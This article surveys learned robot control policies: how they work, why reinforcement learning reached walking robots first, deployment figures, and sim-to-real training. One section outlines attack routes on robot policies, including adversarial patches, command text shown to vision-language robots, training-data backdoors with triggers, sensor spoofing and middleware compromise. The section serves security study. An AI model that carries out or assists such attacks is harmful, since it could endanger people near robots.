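# Deploying robots controlled by learned policies: from laboratory to real-world use, and the security this requires

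## Learned robot policies and how an attacker can reach them

A robot's policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Engineers used to write that function by hand, as equations and rules. A learned policy is a neural network trained either by trial and error in a simulator or on recordings of people doing the task. Such policies are already in commercial use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024) names three makers of four-legged robots (ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics) that report using learned policies for walking, on jobs such as industrial inspection and last-mile delivery.

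Robots also fail without being attacked, so the field distinguishes safety from security. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "security" only for protection against deliberate attack, while "safety" also covers accidents. A robot that hits a box because it overlooked it in poor light has a safety problem. If someone stuck a printed pattern on the box to make the robot overlook it, the collision may look identical, but an adversary caused it. An adversary is a person, machine or program that chooses its actions to make the robot fail.

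### One control cycle of a walking robot

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with twelve motorised leg joints. Under a typical learned policy, it repeats the same cycle fifty times a second.

The cycle begins with the sensors. Encoders measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial unit measures how the body turns and accelerates. Software combines these readings into an estimate of which way is down and how fast the body is moving. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on two ANYmal policies, the simpler of which receives 48 numbers per cycle. Three give the commanded velocity, three the direction of gravity and six the motion of the body. The remaining 36 are the joint angles, joint speeds and the joint targets from the previous cycle. Other policies also receive the shape of the ground. *Learning to Walk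 in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) added 108 terrain heights, which the real robot reads from a map it builds with a laser scanner.

None of these numbers measures how slippery the floor is or how heavy the load is. Some designers therefore feed the network several past sensor frames as well as the current one, as in *Lyapunov-Inspired Sustained Balance on Dynamically Responsive Supports* (2026). The way the body responded to the last few commands gives the network some information about forces that no sensor measures.

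Next the network turns its inputs into twelve outputs, one per joint. This takes very little computing. Walking networks have under ten million parameters, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network run on ANYmal needed 25 microseconds on a single processor thread. Software multiplies each output by a fixed scale and adds the joint's default angle to get that joint's target angle.

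A simpler and faster program then moves the motor. It is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and *GaitSpan* (2026), on a humanoid that walks and runs, gives the usual formula:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second works like a damper. *LocoWM* (2026) uses a stiffness Kp of 50 and a damping Kd of 1 for the legs of a Unitree Go2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels, and caps the torque at 23.5 newton-metres. If a joint is 0.2 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 50 × 0.2 − 1 × 1 = 9 newton-metres. At the same speed but 0.6 radians short, the formula gives 29 newton-metres, which the cap reduces to 23.5. The leg pushes on the ground, the body moves, and the sensors take new readings.

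Frey and colleagues give typical rates of 50 to 200 cycles a second for the policy and 200 to 1,000 for the motor controllers. This arrangement has become standard. *HuMBLE* (2026), for example, runs one small network at 50 cycles a second on every robot it covers, again with PD controllers tracking the targets.

In the 2021 work, Rudin and colleagues sent the network's outputs straight to the physical robot's motors as target angles, without further filtering or checking them against constraints. A design like this matters for security because little besides the motor controller and its limits can stop a bad output from moving the leg.

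### What training optimises

Researchers describe this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state includes everything physically relevant, such as friction and load. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors measure, often with noise and delay, so strictly speaking a robot faces a *partially observable* process. For a walking robot, the action is the set of joint targets.

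The reward is a number that scores each step. Rudin and colleagues calculated it by adding nine terms. The largest rewards matching the commanded speed. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls to 0.37 when the robot is off by half a metre per second. Other terms penalise high torques, jerky joint motion and collisions. The reward is used in training, and a deployed walking policy with frozen weights has no running score that would drop when an attack begins.

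Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations instead of reward. At each moment of a demonstration, the network predicts the expert's next actions, and training reduces the difference between those predictions and what the expert did. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. The term refers to a type of model, although people sometimes list it as a third training method. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes fine-tuning such models both on demonstrations and by reinforcement learning. The type of model determines which inputs an attacker can use, and the training method determines what an attacker could have tampered with beforehand.

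The usual objective of reinforcement learning is the expected discounted sum of rewards. For a policy π it is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value Rudin and colleagues used, a reward one second ahead counts for about 61 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 8 percent. E is the average over everything random in training, including starting positions, sensor noise and pushes. Domain randomisation, which randomly varies friction, mass and other conditions in simulated training, widens the range of situations included in E, but E is still an average.

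### The average case and the worst case

An adversary does not draw its pushes at random. To describe what a policy can still achieve against one, researchers fix a set D of allowed disturbances, for instance all pushes below some force, and define

W(π) = the smallest value, over every d in D, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] under disturbance d

Worst-case training looks for the policy with the largest W. *ADARL* (2025) states the same max-min problem but writes the disturbance as a change in the transition probabilities, and traces the problem to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version for robots in which a second network creates the disturbance by applying forces to the robot's body. The second network's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.

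If the average is taken over the same set D, W can never exceed it, so a good worst case guarantees a good average. But the average can be good even when the worst case is a disaster, because a rare enough disaster barely changes the mean.

A robot can have a nearly perfect average score and a worst-case score of 0. In an invented example, a walking robot receives ten pushes in a row, each from one of four directions. One direction is always bad, and which one depends on the position of the legs. The robot falls only if all ten pushes come from the bad direction; a single push from any other direction lets it recover fully. A tester who picks directions at random has a (1/4)¹⁰ chance of producing a sequence that makes the robot fall, or one in 1,048,576. At twenty seconds each, that many tries would take eight months of continuous testing, with a 37 percent chance of seeing no fall. If a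 run scores 1 when the robot stays up and 0 when it falls, the average score is about 0.999999. An adversary that knows the bad direction for each stance can make the robot fall every time, so the worst-case score is 0.

Suppose an adversary can restart the robot from the same stance and measure how far the body leans after each push. It can try the four directions for the first push, keep the one that causes the most lean, and repeat this for each later push, finding the whole sequence within forty tries. If it learns only whether the robot fell at the end, it has to search a million possible sequences, so its advantage depends largely on feedback after each push. The example also treats random pushes as independent, but wind or a sloping floor may press from one side for minutes, so some bad sequences can occur naturally far more often than the arithmetic suggests.

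Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured a gap of this kind in simulation. Their policies kept a humanoid figure standing from randomly drawn starting poses. Across five separately trained policies, random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while a directed search needed 33. For the directed search, the researchers trained a second network to predict falls from the starting pose, using records from earlier stages of training, when the policy still fell often. They then tested the poses with the highest predicted risk. Every pose came from the ordinary range, and the search involved no pushes or tampering. The method depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, so it could miss an entirely new weakness.

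According to the same paper, random testing needs at least 1/ε trials to give reasonable confidence that a failure rate is below ε. A car that must not cause more than one crash in 100 million miles would therefore need at least 100 million test miles.

Worst-case figures depend on which disturbances D allows. Pinto and colleagues point out that training against an adversary with zero force is the same as ordinary training, while an adversary with unlimited force defeats any policy. Shi and colleagues rule out a push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot for that reason. Calling a policy "robust" therefore means little without specifying the allowed disturbances. Researchers also often let the worst case vary independently from one situation to the next, an assumption that *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts to keep the problem tractable. This assumption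 fits a hostile opponent better than a floor, because a floor's friction does not change in response to when the robot is most vulnerable.

Researchers usually can't compute W either. *ADARL* notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Researchers instead train an adversary and measure how much damage it does. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real, at least in the simulator, but if the attack fails, a better adversary might still have succeeded.

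### The routes of attack

What an attacker can do depends on what they know and what they can access. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and internal signals, and calculate which small change in the input shifts the output most. If the attacker can only observe how the policy responds, they have black-box access. Liu and colleagues add two further types of attacker. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design, such as the architecture, and a system-level attacker reaches the robot's software messages, network links or passwords. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on machine learning in general by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

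The ways to attack a robot's learned policy fall into five groups. The least intrusive is through the behaviour of other agents. A pedestrian who cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera can still change what it records by how they walk. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who control only their own bodies in a shared space. Such an attacker doesn't need the victim policy's weights, but does need many rounds of practice against the policy or a copy of it, and the policy must stay the same. It often does, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

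An attacker may act on the robot itself by pushing the body, making a foot slip, sending awkward velocity commands or corrupting a sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal) and jamming (drowning out the true one) among the sensor attacks. These attacks can require detailed knowledge of the robot's state. The attackers that Shi and colleagues trained never read the policy's weights, but in the main experiments they received the same observations as the policy at every step, which an outsider on the street would not have. The same experiments falsified the estimate of the body's tilt but not the joint encoder readings, because modern encoders have negligible error and the tilt estimate is less reliable.

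An attacker can use images or instructions against robots that take camera pictures or language as input, but not against the 48-number walking policy, which takes neither. Liu and colleagues distinguish two attacks that look alike. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed image designed to change a model's output by corrupting its perception. With a sign that carries a command, the robot may read the text correctly but wrongly treat it as an order. The attacker must get something into the camera's view, or speak or type to the robot. Designing a patch is easiest with white-box access to the target model or a similar one, while a written command may require only a guess at how the robot handles text. Both the patch and the sign must still work when distance, angle and light change.

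Tampering with training data happens before the robot is switched on. The attacker needs write access to demonstrations, a fine-tuning set, or a downloadable model that the developer will use, but doesn't need to know the final weights. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger the attacker chooses. That trigger must be something that can appear in front of the robot. Attackers design backdoors to leave normal performance intact, so good average test results are again weak evidence of how the robot will behave in the worst case.

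The last way to attack the robot is through its computer and network. Robots pass sensor data and commands between programs through middleware such as ROS 2, and some send data to cloud services. An attacker who gains access to these channels through a stolen password or a software flaw can alter readings before they reach the policy or replace the joint targets it sends out. The attacker needs to understand the software and its message formats, but not the neural network. Training the policy to withstand pushes does not help if an attacker replaces its commands to the motors. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues catalogued up to August 2026, half involve cameras and other sensors, while middleware and networking remain comparatively unexplored. They add that these counts show what researchers have studied, not how likely an attack is.

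## Why reinforcement learning reached working robots early

ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes ANYmal, launched its first inspection robot in 2019, but the robot did not meet the job's requirements. It walked less well than robots from competitors such as Boston Dynamics, chief executive Péter Fankhauser recalls in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*. In 2020 the company became the first user of a reinforcement-learning tool from an ETH Zurich laboratory led by Marco Hutter, a co-founder of ANYbotics. By late 2025 about 200 of its robots were in use, and its customers included the oil company BP and the steelmaker Outokumpu.

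Boston Dynamics had taken the lead with controllers that its engineers designed by hand, so learning was not the only way to build a walking robot that people would buy. Reinforcement learning for walking dates back to about 2000, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The paper also describes Learning Locomotion, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA gave six teams the same small four-legged robot. Four teams had completed the challenge when it ended in 2009, but learning made up only a small part of their control software.

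### Cheap trials and a score at every step

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts. According to Hwangbo and colleagues, learning complex skills on a physical robot typically takes weeks or months of continuous running. Their simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer, so they could generate and process a quarter of a billion steps in roughly four hours. Rudin and colleagues later ran both the physics and the learning on a single graphics processor and simulated thousands of robots in parallel. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for rough ground. In one of the settings they tested, the robots collected 98,304 steps between network updates, or 147 million steps over 1,500 updates. One real robot would have to walk for 34 days without interruption to collect that many.

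Better contact physics made faster simulation possible. Ha and colleagues explain that older simulators often treated the ground as a spring. If the spring was soft, the robot's feet sank into the floor, and if it was stiff, the simulator had to use very small time steps, which slowed it down. Newer simulators treat the foot and floor as rigid bodies and calculate contact and friction directly.

Simulated trials help only if they resemble the real task. Tang and colleagues report near-perfect scores in realistic simulated buildings for policies that use a camera to navigate to a given point, but researchers have tested such policies on real robots mostly in laboratories or other limited settings. Some researchers found that the policies transferred badly because real images look different from simulated ones. A policy that senses only the robot's own joints and motion avoids this problem,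 because its simulator has to reproduce one known body and the ground under it, but no lighting or furniture.

A robot can learn to walk without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, directly on the hardware in a modest number of trials. However, Tang and colleagues found that researchers had tested policies trained on physical robots under a much narrower range of conditions than policies trained in simulation.

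Walking is also easy to score, because the simulator computes the body's exact speed at every time step, which allows frequent rewards. If the only reward came at the end of a successful walk, an untrained network would almost never receive one, because the robot would fall within a second. Tang and colleagues link frequent rewards to the more mature uses of reinforcement learning, in contrast to picking up and placing arbitrary objects, where the variety of tasks makes it hard to write a reward in advance.

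Someone still has to write a good reward for walking, though. Hwangbo and colleagues took about two days to tune the reward for walking and about a week for getting up after a fall, largely because they found it hard to write a formula for concerns such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs. A reward can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a humanoid with "Drunken Robot Syndrome" (Morgenstein, in *Deployment-Ready RL*). The largest penalty in training was for falling, so the robot learned to keep its balance with constant stutter steps. Frey and colleagues similarly point out that scoring a robot on how well it matches a commanded speed can keep it from learning to jump over gaps.

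### Contact, computing and the cost of a fall

A walking robot's feet constantly make and break contact with the ground, and the forces on its body change abruptly each time. Engineers designing controllers by hand cannot list these contacts in advance, so they simplify. One popular design, which Hwangbo and colleagues describe, models the robot as a single point of mass on a weightless leg. One module uses this model to choose the next foothold, another plans the foot's path, and a third moves the foot along it. Highly trained engineers spent months tuning such modules for every new robot, and sometimes every new movement.

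People can model contact by hand, as they did for the simulator, but it is hard to use the model to choose good movements while the robot is already moving. Model predictive control, the main alternative to learning, repeatedly predicts a short stretch of the future and searches for the best movements within it. To do this fast enough, it usually relies on a simplified model of the robot. Reinforcement learning only has to run the model forwards, and it does so before anyone switches the robot on.

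ANYmal's motors were harder to simulate than its contact with the ground. Its joints contain springs, and an earlier hand-built model of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues tuned a hand-built model for more than a week, but the policy they trained with it could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. They then trained a small network to predict joint torque, using less than four minutes of recordings from the real joints, and the policy trained with that network walked on the real robot.

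Robot hands also make contact when they insert a peg or fold cloth, but reinforcement learning is less established for these tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that the limits of physics simulation may be holding it back. Learning seems to help most where contact is too complicated to plan in real time but simple enough to simulate.

Trained networks also needed little computing power. Hwangbo and colleagues' network used about 0.1 percent of the computing power on board, while earlier controllers often needed a hundred times as much. Boston Dynamics turned to learning for a similar reason. The previous controller on Spot, its four-legged robot, evaluated dozens of predictive plans, each with its own pattern of steps, in under a millisecond and followed the one with the highest score. Spot went hundreds of hours between falls on average, according to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right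 Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, but the calculations took considerable computing power and energy. Learning reduced both, though the company could have continued without it. The saving depends on the network staying small, and Frey and colleagues note that vision and language models have billions of parameters.

A fall in simulation does no damage, because the program resets the robot. On hardware it can be expensive, and Haarnoja and colleagues warn that extensive trial and error can damage legged robots. Four-legged robots are naturally more stable. Tang and colleagues write that two-legged robots and small drones are more prone to catastrophic failure after a control error. ANYmal can also recover from falls. With the policy that Hwangbo and colleagues trained for this, it righted itself from all nine positions they tried, including one that was almost upside down. But ANYmal weighs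 50 kilograms, and falling onto a person would be a serious accident. Falls in a laboratory or on an industrial site with few people nearby are unlikely to injure anyone, which is a large advantage over cars, where one bad test on a public road can kill someone.

### What buyers wanted

Boston Dynamics reports that customers use Spot in factory inspections, nuclear plant decommissioning and arctic mines. ANYbotics says in *From Robot to Colleague* (Inside Unmanned Systems) that its ANYmal robot reduced workers' exposure to hazardous conditions by 80 percent at a high-voltage site. Another customer had the robot check its pumps with a thermal camera three times a day and projected savings of €350,000 a year from skipping unnecessary maintenance. Both figures come from the company selling the robot, but they show what it thinks its customers care about.

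These buyers pay for inspections and don't need reinforcement learning as such. How the robot walks matters only because it has to reach the equipment. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* credits learning with making ANYmal more robust in difficult surroundings, and says that better sensing of the ground nearby let it climb the steep, open-grated stairs common on industrial sites. Demand for robots to do dull and dangerous work explains why there was a market for walking robots. The failure of the 2019 model suggests why learning helped ANYbotics compete in it.

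Cheaper hardware also mattered. Ha and colleagues explain that electric legs used to need high gear ratios, and friction in the gears made it hard to control the force at a joint. Newer motors produce enough torque with little gearing, so software can control the force by setting the motor current. Companies such as Unitree put this type of motor into inexpensive four-legged robots, which many laboratories bought. Without these robots, far fewer groups could have tested policies trained in simulation on real hardware.

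### Six levels of real-world success

Tang and colleagues graded published work on reinforcement learning in robotics by where its authors had tested it:

- Level 0: only in simulation
- Level 1: in limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: in diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: in confined real-world conditions
- Level 4: in diverse, representative real-world conditions
- Level 5: deployed in commercial products

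The grades depend on the experiments that researchers chose to report, often a single real-world trial, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some grades are subjective. The grades also don't account for task difficulty. No level, including level 5, requires testing a policy against an adversary.

Four-legged walking, already in commercial use at ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, was the most mature application in the survey. The robots are stable and affordable, their physics is easy to simulate, and they can be rewarded frequently during training. City driving has few of these advantages. A policy has to perceive a complicated scene and avoid collisions at speed, and nobody can guarantee how a learned policy will behave. The survey's real-world driving examples were narrow. In one, a car learned to follow a lane and was rewarded for how far it drove before the safety driver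 intervened. In another, researchers put a learned cruise-control policy on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic, but limited its commands with hand-set thresholds.

Teams of robots are also difficult because each robot's behaviour changes while the others are learning, and the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Tang and colleagues found that the best results were limited to cooperating robots with identical rewards, which excludes opponents, the case that matters most for security. Robots that work with people lack realistic simulated people to train with, because human behaviour is hard to model. Practising with real people takes up their time and attention. Robots that only share a corridor with pedestrians have done better, since a few hand-written rules can describe how pedestrians move.

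Humanoids have advanced considerably since the survey appeared in 2024. At that time, companies were demonstrating advanced humanoid skills without publishing whether reinforcement learning had produced them. By July 2026, Frey and colleagues described simulation-trained policies as widely used for legged locomotion and reported that the same core algorithms worked on many body shapes, though proving such policies safe remained an open problem. Morgenstein calls the training recipe standard for four-legged robots but says humanoids trained the same way still move less precisely and smoothly.

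Robotaxis have expanded too. By mid-2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in five American cities. A robotaxi service alone is not a reason to rate reinforcement learning more highly, because a car's software also includes maps, hand-written rules and networks that imitate human drivers. In 2022 Waymo researchers published a method that combined such imitation with reinforcement learning, and tested it in simulation. This shows serious interest in the technique, but not how much of the driving on the road comes from it.

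### Robots compared with other early uses

Companies were using reinforcement learning commercially before it reached ANYmal. By the end of 2018, Google was using it in a system that recommended YouTube videos. Google's data centres are a less clear precedent. In 2016 Google announced that software from its subsidiary DeepMind was reducing the energy needed to cool them, and in 2018 it gave such software direct control of the cooling, but the software worked by predicting the effects of possible settings from recorded data and choosing the best. Language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback came into commercial use later. OpenAI made them the default for its business customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November.

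Robotics was not the first commercial use of reinforcement learning. ANYbotics adopted it in 2020, after YouTube but before ChatGPT, and Spot's learned policy reached customers by 2024, after both. It makes sense that recommendation systems came first, since a poor video recommendation does little harm and every click supplies more data. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that walking robots were among the first products in which a network trained by trial and error moved a machine's body through places its makers did not control.

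### How many robots are in use in 2026

Four-legged robots came first, but humanoids are now the fastest-growing type. The market researcher IDC (2026) reported that more than 18,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025. Over 85 percent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids, about 80 percent of the total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

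Another research firm, Counterpoint Research, counted over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 alone (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots, while entertainment, data production and research made up more than 60 percent. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 for the same months and classed over 70 percent as "industrial and commercial" (reported by the Emirati news agency WAM in *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The two breakdowns can both be right if "commercial" includes robots that greet visitors or perform for them.

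Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Most of the growth came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places. The Chinese maker AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse projects were still mostly trials.

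Forecasts for the whole year are higher. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* predicts that Chinese shipments will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, though the 2025 figure looks like IDC's total for the world, not China. By Counterpoint's count, reaching 62,500 would take about 24,500 shipments in the last quarter, about 50% more than in the third. The Chinese government has a more modest goal for robots doing real work, which is to have the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

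One of the larger deployments planned outside China would put an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots from the British maker Humanoid into the factories of the German industrial supplier Schaeffler by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. The first stage runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites, with box handling in Herzogenaurach and tests of near-full-scale operation in Schweinfurt. Under a separate agreement, Schaeffler will supply joint motors for Humanoid's wheeled robots. Wheeled humanoids need no policy for walking, so one cannot tell from shipment figures how many robots rely on reinforcement learning to move.

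### What three robots learned and what people programmed

Even within one robot, different skills can have different origins, so corrupted demonstrations would affect only the skills that the robot learned from them.

ANYmal learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, and its walking policy is not retrained for each customer's building. To set up an inspection round, a person guides the robot through the site and shows it what to inspect. The robot then repeats the round by itself, avoids obstacles and can change its route or return to base if something unexpected happens, Fankhauser told Inside Unmanned Systems.

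Spot's walking combines a learned policy with a model predictive controller. Boston Dynamics trained the policy in over a million simulations to handle the part of the walking strategy that was hardest to program, and kept the controller for the part it already did well. The company acknowledges that this design largely keeps the limits of the hand-built model. Researchers have gone further with their own learned policies. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes one that ran the robot at over 5.2 metres a second, more than three times the default controller's top speed, though customers' robots do not use this policy.

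Boston Dynamics trains its humanoid robot, Atlas, using both trial and error and human examples. To make it walk, run and dance smoothly, engineers recorded human movement, adapted it to the robot's body and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that follows it, as Morgenstein explains. The recordings determine the style of movement, and the robot learns in simulation to keep its balance while reproducing it. Training for handling objects is closer to pure imitation. Operators wearing virtual-reality equipment steer Atlas through a task while a model predictive controller helps move its body, and the company then trains a neural network on the recordings, according to The Robot Report.

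## How a policy moves from simulation to daily work

A simulated robot never quite matches the physical one. Its motors respond too quickly, the floor it walks on is too uniform, and the simulator contains exact values for things that no real sensor measures. Developers have a technique for each of these differences. These techniques are often enough for walking, but policies that handle objects usually need practice on the real robot as well.

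### From the simulator to the robot

Work often starts with the motors. A simulator can apply exactly the torque that the PD formula gives, whereas a real motor produces it slightly late and loses part of it to friction. Engineers record a real joint in motion and adjust the simulated one until it moves the same way. If the joint is too complicated for that, they can train a network on the recording, as Hwangbo and colleagues did for ANYmal. Their network's inputs were the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, at the current moment and two slightly earlier ones. Either kind of model is reliable only for movements similar to the recorded ones.

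Some quantities cannot be determined from recordings because they are unknown or keep changing, such as how slippery the floor will be or how much the robot will carry. Developers handle these with domain randomisation, varying the values in simulation so that one network has to cope with many of them. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a simulated test for robot arms, varies the same kinds of condition and gives an idea of the ranges: friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2, objects from 50 grams to 2 kilograms, lighting from 200 to 2,000 lux, and cameras tilted by up to five degrees. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, trained its robots' balance controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive randomisation.

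If the ranges of simulated conditions are too narrow, the real robot may operate outside them, but if they are too wide, the robot may move cautiously everywhere, because a gait that is safe on ice is slow on concrete. The simulator also draws conditions at random, so it rarely produces the particular combination an adversary would choose.

A simulated robot controlled by an untrained network would fall every time on stairs, and the network would learn very little. Developers therefore raise the difficulty gradually, from what the network can handle early in training to what the real site will demand. Rudin and colleagues moved a simulated robot to rougher ground after it crossed its patch, and back to easier ground if it covered less than half the commanded distance. Without gradual steps, developers might have to leave the hardest ground out of the simulation, and the robot would first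 encounter it at work.

A different problem is that the simulator provides too much information, including the exact friction under each foot, the force of every contact and the true shape of the ground. A policy that receives these values learns quickly but cannot run on a real robot, which has no sensors for most of them. Developers therefore train two networks. The teacher receives the full information and learns by reinforcement. The student receives only the readings that the real robot will have, usually with a short history, and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. During this stage, the student typically steers the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the right action for each situation, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. The student can't fully match the teacher because it can detect a slippery floor from its past readings only after the first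 slip.

The student then runs on the physical robot, where timing and calibration still cause trouble. Timing is especially hard for large image-based policies because the scene changes while they compute. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) found it critical to compute the next movements while the arm was still carrying out the current ones. Calibration matters because no two robots are exactly alike. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes robots that calibrate themselves so the same policy can run on each of them.

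### Learning on the physical robot

According to an industry analyst's article from City News Service, a model for handling objects in factories scores 30 to 60 when trained only on simulated data, and about 80 once real data from training grounds are added. Its success rate rises above 98 percent only with data from the production line, which include oil stains, changing light and badly placed parts. The article does not define the score, so the figures show little beyond the order of the three stages.

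Most of the real data are demonstrations. An operator steering a robot remotely sees and acts with a delay and therefore moves slowly, and a network trained to imitate the operator learns to move slowly too. To overcome this, several groups now let the robot practise the task and learn from the results.

Physical Intelligence uses a method named RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied it to a vision-language-action model in *π*0.6*. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one task. Next, the robot attempted the task itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

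A second network, the value function, learned from these attempts to predict how many steps remained until success. RECAP uses it to judge individual actions. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of extra points. The advantage of an action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, is

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after those steps − value now

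If the value function predicts 100 more steps, the current value is −100. If ten steps later it predicts only 80 more, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If it still predicts 95 more, the advantage is −5.

Amin and colleagues then retrained the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with a short text label on each action. The label was positive if the advantage exceeded a threshold set for the task or if the action was a human correction. In use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Bad attempts remain useful because the network learns what distinguishes them from good ones.

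Practice more than doubled the policy's throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, on the two harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, compared with the version that had learned from demonstrations alone. Failures on those tasks fell by about half. The finished policy's success rates exceeded 90 percent on everything except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts because those were among the hardest items. Throughput on assembling cardboard boxes fell after the first round of practice but had doubled by the end of the second. Each round took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene.

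In a separate experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Developers can remove a fault with a modest amount of practice, which is encouraging for safety, but they have to know about the fault first.

Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used the box-folding robot to make packaging for a real factory. The system still relied on people to judge attempts, reset the scene and step in. It learned in batches, so its weights did not change while the robot was working.

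In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small policy for each of eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and unscrewing a nut. They too began with human demonstrations, and for most tasks a person pressed a key to mark success. The better of two baseline policies trained only by imitation succeeded in 67.8 percent of trials on average. Several rounds of collecting attempts and retraining on the stored data raised the average to 91.8 percent. In a short final stage, the robot learned from new attempts made with its latest policy, which removed the remaining failures. The whole programme took 12.5 hours of demonstrations and about 85 hours of robot practice.

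The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 trials, which covered eight tasks and two versions of the policy, mostly with 50 trials for each combination. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent. For towel folding, where one version succeeded in all 250 trials, the upper limit is about 1.2 percent. A juice-making robot also served visitors in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

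The robot's success rate fell when conditions changed. It averaged 90 percent with new surfaces, shapes or materials, and 96 percent when people pulled, pushed or tapped the objects during the task. With a new container to pour into, the robot succeeded 60 percent of the time, even after extra training. These are good results, but the people disturbing the objects were not looking for the disturbance most likely to make the robot fail.

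Nobody has run the two methods on the same tasks, so their success rates do not show which is better. Lei and colleagues built their method on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, but Amin and colleagues tried a version of PPO on T-shirt folding and found that it performed far worse than RECAP. Their model has over four billion parameters, and they were reusing data collected by other versions of the policy, which forced them to keep PPO's updates very small. Either difference from Lei and colleagues' setup might explain why PPO worked less well for them.

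### What companies report

Most workplace figures come from the companies that build or buy the robots, and those companies give few details of how they counted. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an outside report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots that navigate, deliver and inspect were in commercial use, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. Warehouse picking was the main exception. Roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99 percent and possibly at 99.9 percent.

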